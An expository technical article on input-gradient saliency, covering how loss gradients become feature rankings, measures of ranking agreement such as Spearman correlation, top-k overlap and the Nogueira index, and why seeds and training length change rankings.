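# Input-gradient saliency as a measure of feature importance: how rankings vary with training epoch and random seed

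## How a loss gradient becomes a ranking of input features

Input-gradient saliency scores how much each input of a neural network matters to the network's output. The inputs, or features, can be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the activity levels of thousands of genes. A feature's score is the size of a derivative, which measures how fast the network's output, or its error, changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Sorting the features by score gives a ranking. Engineers use this ranking to check what a model relies on, and scientists use it to choose variables worth studying.

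Saliency scores take little computation, but they are less stable than they look in a ranked list. Retraining the same network with a different random seed, or taking the derivatives a little earlier in training, can change the order of the features while accuracy hardly changes. Part of this instability comes from the networks, and part comes from the analyst's decisions in turning derivatives into a ranking, each of which can change which feature comes first.

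### The network and its training

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each of several classes. In a neural network that function contains a large number of adjustable values, the weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer of units to the next. The last layer produces one unbounded score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities that add up to one:

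$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

A loss measures how far those probabilities are from the right answer. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Training is a search for weights that make the loss small on a set of labelled examples. It starts from random weights, goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. One pass through the training data is an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved during training is a checkpoint. The seed is the number that sets a run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the batches. Two runs with the same data, architecture and settings but different seeds end up with different weights.

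The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight shows which way to shift that weight during training. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives together. A forward pass computes and stores the output of every unit. A backward pass then starts at the loss and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, multiplying by the local derivative at each step. At every layer, this gives the derivatives for the weights, which are used to update them, and the derivatives for the layer's inputs, which are needed only to continue to the layer below. At the bottom of the network, those inputs are the input features. Training doesn't use their derivatives, but computing them takes just one more multiplication. According to Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, computing a full set of derivatives this way takes no more computation than four to six evaluations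 of the original function, however many inputs it has.

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input feature, computed at one input with the weights held fixed. A feature's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had already proposed the gradient of a predicted class probability as an explanation of single predictions. The sign of each entry shows whether raising the feature raises or lowers the probability, and the absolute value shows by how much. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made early use of the gradient for deep image networks. They trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and set out to rank the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on a class score.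 Their argument starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and that function's weights are the input gradient.

A gradient only describes how a network responds to small changes in an image, so saliency can miss features that matter under larger changes. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) outputs zero at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and still outputs zero after any small change to the inputs. Both features therefore get a saliency of zero, even though setting both to zero would raise the output to 1. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls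 this the method's saturation problem.

### The loss gradient, written out

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a logit, while other work differentiates the loss. The two are easy to confuse. Molnar's chapter, for example, introduces the method as the gradient of the loss but then gives a recipe that uses the class score. A short derivation gives the exact relation between the two gradients.

Let $t_c$ be the label, equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so that the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\sum_c t_c \log p_c$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, begin with the derivative of the softmax. Raising a logit raises the probability of its own class at the rate $p_c(1 - p_c)$ and lowers the probability of every other class $i$ at the rate $p_c\,p_i$. Put that into the loss and nearly everything cancels:

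$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c$$

One more use of the chain rule takes this down to feature $j$ of the input:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_j}$$

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients of all the classes, where the weight on each class is the network's error on that class.

For example, a network with two input features, a and b, and two classes might have a logit of z = 2a − b for class 1 and a fixed logit of zero for class 0. At a = b = 1, z is 1 and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If the correct label is 1, the error is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Multiplying the logit gradient, (2, −1), by this error gives the loss gradient, (−0.538, 0.269). Raising a would lower the loss, and raising b would increase it. Ranked by absolute value, a comes first, with twice the saliency of b.

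In this example, the loss gradient and the logit gradient rank the features the same way. At any given input, this is always true when only one logit varies, because one gradient is a multiple of the other. When more than one logit varies, the rankings can differ. Suppose a third feature c adds 5c to both logits. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so c has no effect on any probability and its loss gradient is zero. Its logit gradient is 5, which ranks it first.

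*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss or its gradient. Lerma and Lucas point out that two training runs could therefore produce networks that behave identically around some input but give opposite rankings by logit gradient.

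Simonyan and colleagues, however, chose the class score over the probability because a network can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others, and they wanted to see the evidence for that class alone. They gave this reason for a companion method, which generates an image to maximise a class score, and reported that maximising the probability gave poorer pictures. For comparing networks across seeds, the softmax argument seems stronger, since logit gradients may differ between networks that make identical predictions. Loss gradients can also be misleading, because Srinivas and Fleuret show that they can diverge a good deal between networks with similar loss values.

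Differentiating the probability of the correct class instead of the loss gives the same feature ranking at a given input. Lerma and Lucas show that the loss gradient equals minus the probability gradient divided by the probability. The divisor is the same for every feature, so dividing by it doesn't change their order.

The divisor and the error term both matter when several inputs are combined. In the loss gradient, the correct class has the weight −(1 − p), where p is its probability, and the weights of the other classes add up to 1 − p. All these weights therefore shrink towards zero as the network becomes confident in the correct class, as it usually does late in training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies the same factor in language models and suggests a different loss, the negative log-odds of the correct class, whose gradient with respect to the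 logits does not shrink at high confidence.

### From one input to a whole dataset

Most uses of a ranking need one list for a dataset, not one per input. The common recipe averages saliency over N examples:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}(x_n)\right|$$

*An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume* (2022), a paper on the geometry of Sasaki-Einstein manifolds, ranks its features by applying this formula over the training set, though each part of the formula could be chosen differently.

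The ranking can depend on whether a method averages gradients before or after taking absolute values. *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) takes absolute values first, as above, while *Embedded methods for feature selection in neural networks* (2020) averages first. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, trained a small network on simulated data with three features, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. The target is X₁² − 0.5X₂ plus a little noise, so X₃ is irrelevant. The derivative of the target with respect to X₁ is 2X₁, which is positive for half the examples and negative for the other half. Its average is about zero, so a ranking by signed average would place X₁, the most influential feature, about level with the irrelevant X₃. The average absolute derivative is about 1.6 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, which correctly ranks X₁ above X₂.

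Signed averages show whether a feature pushes the output up or down, but they make a poor ranking whenever the direction varies. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise found that plain gradient methods depended consistently on taking absolute values. Its results on whether to use logits or probabilities for those methods fluctuated.

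Pizarroso and colleagues prefer the root mean square, which gives large derivatives more weight by squaring them before averaging. For example, if one feature has a derivative of 1 everywhere and another has a derivative of 10 on 4% of the examples and zero on the rest, their mean absolute values are 1 and 0.4, but their root mean squares are 1 and 2. The second feature therefore ranks higher under the root mean square. If its derivative is 10 on only 0.5% of the examples, however, its root mean square is 0.7 and it ranks lower under both measures. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) warns that a feature that matters strongly for a few inputs can get a low rank overall, and proposes looking at the distribution of the derivatives instead of one number.

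An average of loss gradients weights each example's logit gradient by the network's error on that example. Suppose two examples have logit gradients of size (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the first and 0.40 on the second. Averaging the logit gradients gives (2, 1.5), which ranks the first feature higher. Multiplying them by the errors of 0.05 and 0.60 before averaging gives (0.375, 0.625), which ranks the second feature higher. The loss-based ranking therefore mostly reflects the examples that the network gets wrong or nearly wrong. That may be useful to someone looking for errors, but *A scalable saliency-based Feature selection method with instance level information* (2019) treats it as a defect and replaces the loss with a "gain function" whose gradient is large on correctly classified examples.

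The choice of units is the least interesting mathematically but probably the most misleading. In the example with z = 2a − b, suppose a is a length in metres. Converting it to centimetres makes its values 100 times larger, so the same function needs a weight of 0.02 instead of 2. The saliency of a then falls from 0.538 to 0.00538, and b ranks first with 0.269, although every prediction stays the same.

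The standard remedy is to express each feature in standard deviations, which multiplies its raw derivative by its standard deviation in the data. If a has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and b has a standard deviation of 1 in its own unit, the standardised scores are 0.054 and 0.269, and b ranks first whatever unit is used for a. Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs for this reason. The score then measures sensitivity to a typical change in this dataset rather than to a unit change, so it shifts if the spread of the data shifts.

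There is some theory behind the standardised version. Kucherenko and Iooss review the link between average squared derivatives and a feature's share of the variance in the output, counting its interactions with other features. For independent, normally distributed features that share is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2\,\nu_j}{V}$$

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the feature, νⱼ the mean squared derivative and V the variance of the output. The bound works in one direction only. A tiny score proves that a feature contributes little to the variance. A large score proves nothing of the kind: the function 0.01 sin(1000x) has slopes of up to 10 and never moves by more than 0.01 from zero. Kucherenko and Iooss note that for highly nonlinear models the ranking by derivatives and the ranking by variance can differ widely. Gradients are on firmer ground for throwing features out than for ordering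 the ones that remain, and even that assurance leans on an independence that real features seldom have.

When a feature consists of several numbers, the analyst has to combine their derivatives into one score. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's three colour channels. *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks in CTR Prediction* (2018), which covers networks that predict clicks on advertisements, averages over the eight numbers that encode each group of features. *An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume* also averages over each feature's components, of which there are up to 42, because features with more components could otherwise have skewed the comparison.

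A last variant multiplies the gradient by the value of the feature, which can change the ranking. At a = 0.2 and b = 1, the loss gradient of the small network is (−1.291, 0.646), which ranks a first by magnitude, while the products are (−0.258, 0.646), which rank b first. Changing units does not affect the product, since going from metres to centimetres divides the derivative by 100 and multiplies the value by 100. However, the product depends on where zero lies. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function on images of handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input gives different maps.

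### Other attribution methods

Studies of saliency often compare it with several other methods that score each feature. Sankaran's lecture notes, *Saliency Maps* (2026), and a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), cover the gradient-based methods in more detail.

- Integrated Gradients averages the input gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies each average by the feature's distance from the baseline.
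- SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added.
- Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer of an image network and uses the gradients there to weight that layer's activation maps, which gives a coarse map of regions.
- DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input instead of derivatives, so that a saturated unit can still receive credit.
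- LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's predictions on altered copies of one input.
- SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory: a feature's score is its average effect on the prediction when it joins the other features in every possible order.

These methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of their disagreements to unstated choices, such as the baseline, and cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A change of method can therefore be mistaken for a change in the network, so a fair test of seeds or epochs has to keep the method and all its settings fixed.

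### What the ranking is about

A ranking of input features can describe either what a given network responds to or what matters in the process that produced the data. Baehrens and colleagues distinguished between the two. They first defined an explanation vector for the Bayes classifier, which is the best classifier possible with full knowledge of how inputs and labels occur together. Since nobody has that knowledge, they then defined another for the learned classifier.

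Sankaran's notes give an example of a feature that matters to a network but not to the disease it is meant to detect. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that classified chest X-rays as COVID-19 or healthy, and a saliency map highlighted a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The map correctly showed that the network was using the tag as a shortcut, but it would be absurd to read it as an account of the disease.

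When the top features look plausible, it is harder to remember that a gradient ranking describes the trained network and not the thing being studied. Victor (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, ranked 90,579 molecular measurements from 13 coral samples by the average size of a gradient, in this case the gradient of the network's internal encoding of the data, with every measurement in standardised units. The networks separated heat-stressed samples from the others well above chance. But they performed about as well with 1,300 measurements drawn at random, within the same quotas for each type of data, as with the 1,300 highest-scoring ones, and the high-scoring lists agreed across seeds no better than random lists did. The lists therefore describe the networks Victor trained and are not lists of markers of heat stress in coral.

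## How to measure disagreement between rankings

Victor's finding that the coral lists agreed no better than random ones depended on the choice of what to vary between the lists and how to measure agreement so that random lists have a known value. Saliency studies make these choices differently, so results that look contradictory can be answers to different questions.

### Stability to the input, the seed and the checkpoint

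A feature's saliency depends on the input, the training seed and the checkpoint used to compute the gradient. Varying each in turn while keeping the other two fixed gives three separate tests.

Input stability concerns small changes to the input of a single trained network. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to an image that are too small to see and leave the predicted class alone, but rearrange the saliency. They used random changes as a baseline. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) gives an example with a photograph of a bull mastiff. The original and the altered copy look the same and get class probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet their saliency maps are very different. Sarpong and Commey give a standard formula for the worst case, max-sensitivity, where φ(x) is the vector of scores at input x and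 r is the largest change allowed:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \sup_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that tests based on such attacks also depend on how easily the network itself is fooled. It instead compares inputs that the network treats as similar.

Between-seed variation is the difference in saliency at the same input between networks trained identically except for the seed. Within-run variation is the same difference between checkpoints of one training run.

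A method can do well on one of these tests and fail another. For example, if a linear model has two features that are identical in the data, one training run might put all the weight on the first and another run all of it on the second. The gradient of a linear model is the same at every input, so input stability is perfect, but the two runs rank the features in opposite orders. If every seed instead produces a network that computes max(x₁, x₂), the saliencies match across seeds at every input, but near x₁ = x₂ a tiny change to the input can move all the saliency from one feature to the other.

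SmoothGrad's averaging removes much of the visible noise, but Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that its maps still vary with the seed. Victor computed the scores for the coral networks after only 20 training steps at a low learning rate, when the weights had moved little from their random starting values. Different seeds gave unrelated lists, although neighbouring checkpoints would presumably have given similar ones. A claim that saliency maps are "robust" often refers only to input stability, which does not show that the maps would stay similar after retraining.

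### Comparing whole rankings and top features

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If feature j has rank $r_j$ in one ranking of d features and rank $r'_j$ in the other, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{d}(r_j-r'_j)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. When features are tied, for instance because many pixels have a gradient of exactly zero, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks.

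With more than two networks, the usual practice is to average ρ over all pairs. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman’s Rho to Measure the Stability*, give an example with five features, whose ranks in three runs are (5, 3, 1, 4, 2), (4, 3, 1, 5, 2) and (5, 3, 2, 4, 1). The three pairwise correlations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so the average is 0.87. They prove that this average always equals

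$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f} s_f^2}{(d^2-1)/12}$$

where $s_f^2$ is the variance of feature f's rank across runs. They also stress that the result is an estimate from a sample of runs, and that's easy to forget when the number of pairs is large. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, for example, compared 24 networks in 276 pairs, but the pairs share networks, so they contain much less information than 276 independent comparisons would.

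Spearman correlation gives every position equal weight, whereas most users only look at the top of the list. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the k highest-ranked features two rankings have in common. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) expresses this count as a proportion. If A and B are the two sets of k features, the top-k overlap is

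$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}$$

The Jaccard distance divides by the number of features that appear in either set:

$$J = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, used this distance to compare the most important words in a text across seeds. They left out the other words because most had scores close to zero. For two sets of equal size, either measure can be computed from the other. A Jaccard distance of 50% means that the sets share two thirds of their features, though it is easy to misread as meaning that they share half.

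High correlation and low overlap can occur together, as in these two rankings of ten features:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in network 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank in network 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Four features move by two places each, so the squared differences add up to 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/990 = 0.90. But the top three are A, B and C in one network and A, D and E in the other, so the top-3 overlap is 0.33 and the Jaccard distance is 0.8. An analyst who keeps three features would replace two of them after retraining, despite the correlation of 0.90. Conversely, if both networks had the same top three in the same order but ranked the other seven features in opposite orders, the overlap would be 1 and the correlation only 0.32.

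### Near-ties

Suppose one network gives ten features scores of 0.505, 0.504, 0.503 and so on down to 0.496, and a second network gives the same scores in reverse order. The Spearman correlation is −1 and the top-3 overlap is zero, the worst possible values. But no feature's score differs by more than 0.009, or about 2%, between the networks. Both respond almost equally to all ten features, so the reversed ranking reflects only tiny differences in score.

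Comparing the raw scores avoids this problem but makes the result depend on their scale. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) defends comparing top features because the absolute size of a saliency score means little, since people nearly always rescale the maps before looking at them. Loss gradients also shrink as a network becomes more confident, so two networks could rank every feature identically and still have scores that differ tenfold.

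Cosine similarity divides the inner product of two score vectors by the product of their lengths, so overall scale does not affect it. In the near-tied example it is 0.9999. However, absolute values are never negative, so their cosine similarity stays high even when the networks have nothing in common. If every gradient entry were independent normal noise of equal variance, the absolute values would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.64.

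Whether a swap in the ranking is meaningful depends on the gap between the two scores. If no score changes by more than ε, two features can swap places only if their scores were within 2ε of each other. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* applies similar reasoning to changes in the input. It guarantees that at least i of the top K features will stay in the top K if the gap between the i-th and (2K − i)-th largest scores is large enough. For eight of the top ten, that is the gap between the 8th and 12th largest scores. Comparing only the top features removes near-ties among unimportant features, but not those around the cut-off. A sensible check is to compare the gap at the cut-off with how much those scores vary between seeds.

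### Overlap expected by chance

Two random sets of k features out of d have an average overlap of k/d. In the ten-feature example that is 0.30, so the observed 0.33 is hardly better than chance. With k = 8, the chance overlap would be 0.80, and even networks that disagreed as much as possible would have an overlap of 0.75. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares the top half of the words in each sentence, for which chance alone gives 0.5. It also replaces negative Spearman correlations with zero, which raises the average for unrelated rankings from 0 to about 0.09 in 20-word sentences.

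Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures of how consistently a method selects features. None had all five of the properties they wanted, one of which is a constant expected value under random selection. Their own index has all five. Suppose that M runs each select some of the d features, $\bar{k}$ on average, and that $\hat p_f$ is the share of runs that select feature f. The index is

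$$\hat\Phi = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d}s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)},\qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

The numerator measures how much the selection of a feature varies from run to run, and the denominator is the value it would have on average if every run chose at random. The index is 1 when all runs select the same features and 0 on average when they choose at random. For two sets of the same size k it reduces to

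$$\frac{\text{overlap}-k/d}{1-k/d}$$

which is 0.05 in the ten-feature example. Nogueira and colleagues show that the index is a special case of Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters such as doctors who sort the same patients into categories. They borrow its conventional scale, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent, and they derive confidence intervals, which matter when a study has only a few seeds.

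The index was designed for resampled training data, but it works equally well for seeds, as long as the effects of resampling and seed are measured separately. Victor did this and found that lists from the same seed but different training samples overlapped more than lists from the same samples but different seeds. One weakness of the index is that if one run selects a feature and another selects a near-copy of it, this counts as full disagreement, even though the two networks may be using the same information.

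### Similarity between different inputs

The chance baseline assumes that every feature is equally likely to rank at the top. In many datasets, a few features dominate for almost every input, so two explanations can overlap substantially even if they reflect little about the particular input. Black and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the saliency of 24 randomly chosen inputs in the same network.

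Their data on Taiwanese credit customers, with 32 features, show how much the baseline matters. The top-5 overlap between seeds for the same customer was 0.76, against 0.16 expected by chance. Different customers in the same network had an overlap of 0.55. The formula above corrects 0.76 to 0.72 when the baseline is chance, and to 0.47 when the baseline is 0.55. The networks agree well on which features matter for customers in general, but less well on how those features differ between customers.

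Between-seed agreement can fall below the same-network figure. In a linear model, for example, the saliency is the same at every input, so the same-network figure is 1 no matter how much the seeds disagree. A high same-network figure is not necessarily a defect, since it may mean that the same features matter at every input.

### Measures for images

Spearman correlation and top-k overlap take no account of where a pixel is. Shuffling the pixels of two saliency maps in the same way would change neither number, although it would make both maps unreadable. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps through a small window that moves across the image. In each window it combines the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of the two maps:

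$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by a number near zero. The average over all windows is 1 if the maps are identical and less than 1 otherwise. The formula uses means and variances, so the analyst has to put both maps on the same scale first.

The signal-to-noise ratio covers a whole set of retrained networks at once. Woerl and colleagues compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every pixel's score over the networks, and divide the length of one vector by the length of the other:

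$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

Below 1, the variation between networks is larger than the part they share. At 1, the maps of two networks would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

This ratio also needs a baseline, which depends on whether the gradients are signed or absolute. Woerl and colleagues use signed gradients, for which pure noise has a true ratio of zero. An estimate from 30 networks would still be about 0.18 because the noise doesn't cancel completely. With absolute values, pure normal noise gives about 1.3, so a ratio above 1 would not be evidence of a shared signal. Differences in overall gradient size between networks also lower the ratio, even if all the rankings agree.

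Woerl and colleagues point out that the ratio does not describe the structure of the noise. The same value could come from fine speckle, which a viewer would ignore, or from a highlight that moves from a dog's head to the background. They therefore also checked their results with SSIM and by looking at the maps, since no single measure fully captures what people see.

### Choosing a measure

An analyst choosing features needs the average ranking over the dataset, cut off at the number of features to keep. The Nogueira index across seeds suits this use best. The same-network baseline matters little here, because the analyst wants features that rank high at almost every input. Spearman correlation is more useful when the whole order matters, for example when an analyst averages ranks over several networks.

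For explaining a single decision, the relevant measure is the top-k overlap at that input, reported next to the same-network baseline. The signs of the gradients are also needed, though saliency discards them. If two networks both rank income first for a loan applicant, but a higher income raises the score in one and lowers it in the other, the applicant gets opposite advice. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) uses three measures that include the sign. The first, sign agreement, is the share of the top-k features that appear in both lists with the same sign. The second is stricter and requires both lists to contain the same features with the same signs. The third requires every feature in either list to have the same sign in both networks, even if it appears in only one list, so it is less sensitive to near-ties at the cut-off.

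For heatmaps, computing SSIM between pairs of networks' maps comes closer to measuring what a viewer notices than comparing pixel rankings does. The signal-to-noise ratio also measures how much of the map the networks share. If the viewer mainly wants to know which part of the image matters, the distance between two maps' centres of mass is a simpler measure. Ghorbani and colleagues designed one of their attacks to increase this distance, reasoning that the centre of mass often captures the user's attention.

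## Why equally accurate networks can rank features differently

Training changes a network's weights only to reduce the loss on the training data. When many sets of weights reduce it about equally well, the random seed determines which set a run ends with, and different sets can rank the features differently. This happens even in a weighted sum of two features, where a few lines of algebra describe it exactly.

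### Two identical features

Let a model compute f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, like a temperature recorded twice. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the loss derivative from each weight. By the chain rule, that derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,x_j$$

Since x₁ = x₂, both weights get the same update at every step. Their difference keeps its initial value however long training lasts.

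Suppose a linear model has two features that always share the same value, and the target equals that value. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. If one seed starts at (0.30, −0.10) and another at (−0.10, 0.30), training adds 0.40 to each weight, so the runs end at (0.70, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.70). Both runs make the same prediction on every example. But the gradient of a linear model's output with respect to its inputs is its weights, so the two runs rank the features in opposite orders.

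Each ranking is correct for its own model. Raising x₁ alone by 1 raises the first model's output by 0.70 and the second's by 0.30. But x₁ never changes alone in the data, so no amount of such data could show which model is right. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) mention a similar case in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* as a limit of their test of saliency. If every feature is negative in one class and positive in the other, no feature is more informative than the rest, so a ranking of them carries no information.

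### Nearly identical features

Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated features behave almost the same way. Suppose that both features are standardised and have correlation r, and that the loss is half the mean squared error. Write s for the sum of the weights, d for their difference, and s* and d* for the values that minimise the loss. With step size η, each step of gradient descent on the full dataset gives

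$$s_{t+1}-s^*=\big[1-\eta(1+r)\big](s_t-s^*)$$

$$d_{t+1}-d^*=\big[1-\eta(1-r)\big](d_t-d^*)$$

At r = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the error in the sum is multiplied by 0.801 at each step, so it halves in about 3 steps. The error in the difference is multiplied by 0.999 and takes about 693 steps to halve. After 20 steps, about 1% of the error in the sum remains, compared with 98% of the error in the difference.

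The slow part hardly affects accuracy. If the best weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the target has a variance of about 1, a model with weights (0.70, 0.30) has a mean squared error only 0.0008 above the minimum, so a loss curve would look flat long before the weights had settled.

When the correlation r is below 1, the seed's influence eventually fades. If the best weights are (0.6, 0.4), the difference between them is 0.20, so a run that starts with a difference of −0.40 has an error of −0.60. Its ranking becomes correct once the size of the error falls below 0.20, which takes about 1,100 steps. If the best weights are equal, the difference shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so two runs can keep opposite rankings even as the features' scores become almost equal. Disagreement between runs therefore depends on both the correlation and how similar the features' best weights are.

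### More features than examples

Training can also leave part of the starting weights unchanged when no two features are strongly correlated. If every unit in the first layer is connected to every feature, each training example contributes a multiple of its input vector to the update of a unit's weights. The total change is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs, so any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of those inputs stays the same.

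With N examples and d features, plain gradient descent leaves each unit's weights unchanged in at least d − N directions. In Victor's coral data, with 13 samples and 90,579 measurements, it could change each unit's weights in at most 13 directions.

A linear model with one training example shows how the starting weights can change a ranking. If the input is (1, 2) and the target is 5, the model fits when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Training can only add multiples of (1, 2) to the weights. A model that starts at (1, 0) gains 0.8 times that vector and ends at (1.8, 1.6), while one that starts at (0, 1) gains 0.6 times it and ends at (0.6, 2.2). Both models fit perfectly, but x₁ ranks higher in the first and x₂ ranks higher in the second.

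Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They fix the output weights, train the first layer, and assume that the data leave ℓ of the d input directions unused. If k of the m hidden units are active at an input, the output gradient in the unused directions has, with high probability, a length of at least

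$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

This value is about 0.5 when half the units are active and nearly all directions are unused. Melamed and colleagues wanted to explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a trained network, and did not compare seeds. But the gradient they describe comes from the random starting weights, so a different seed would give a different gradient.

In their setting, with 10,000 features and half the units active, a rough estimate is that the leftover weights give each feature a random derivative with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The largest of 10,000 such values is typically about 0.028. A feature whose learned derivative is well below 0.028 would be hard to distinguish from features that rank highly by chance.

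Real data seldom have exactly zero variance in any direction. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For a linear model with squared loss, the error along a principal direction with variance v is multiplied by 1 − ηv at each step, so the model learns slowly along low-variance directions. The correlated pair is an example, because the difference between its two weights lies along a direction with variance 1 − r.

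Convolutional networks are less prone to this problem because they apply the same small filters all over an image, so even a few photographs give the first layer thousands of different patches to learn from.

### Weight decay and Adam

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, any part of the weights that the loss gradient doesn't change shrinks to (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of its initial size after T steps. Melamed and colleagues prove that their upper bound on the leftover gradient shrinks by the same factor, and that starting from smaller weights also lowers the bound. The decay can be slow. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, without momentum, this part of the weights takes about 13,900 steps to halve.

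When there are many features and few examples, weight decay improves the ranking because the random derivatives shrink while the useful ones persist. It helps less with two identical features. Their weights move closer together, but the difference between them keeps its sign, so the features' scores converge, but networks that ranked them in opposite orders still do.

Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. Identical features have identical gradient histories, so the difference between their weights still stays fixed. When there are more features than examples, the rescaling can move the weights outside the span of the training inputs. The proofs by Melamed and colleagues assume ordinary or stochastic gradient descent, so they don't cover this case.

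The result still depends on the starting weights. In the one-example model above, Adam would move both weights by the same amount at every step, ignoring a small constant in its formula. The run from (1, 0) would end at (2.33, 1.33) and the run from (0, 1) at (1, 2). These final weights differ from those of plain gradient descent, but the top-ranked feature still differs between the two runs.

### Do starting weights explain the gradients of trained networks?

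Shah and colleagues tested whether randomness left over from initialisation explained the poor quality of saliency in ordinary image networks. On four image benchmarks, they plotted the gradient at every pixel before training against its value after training. The values were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times larger. They concluded that random initialisation has little effect on the final gradients.

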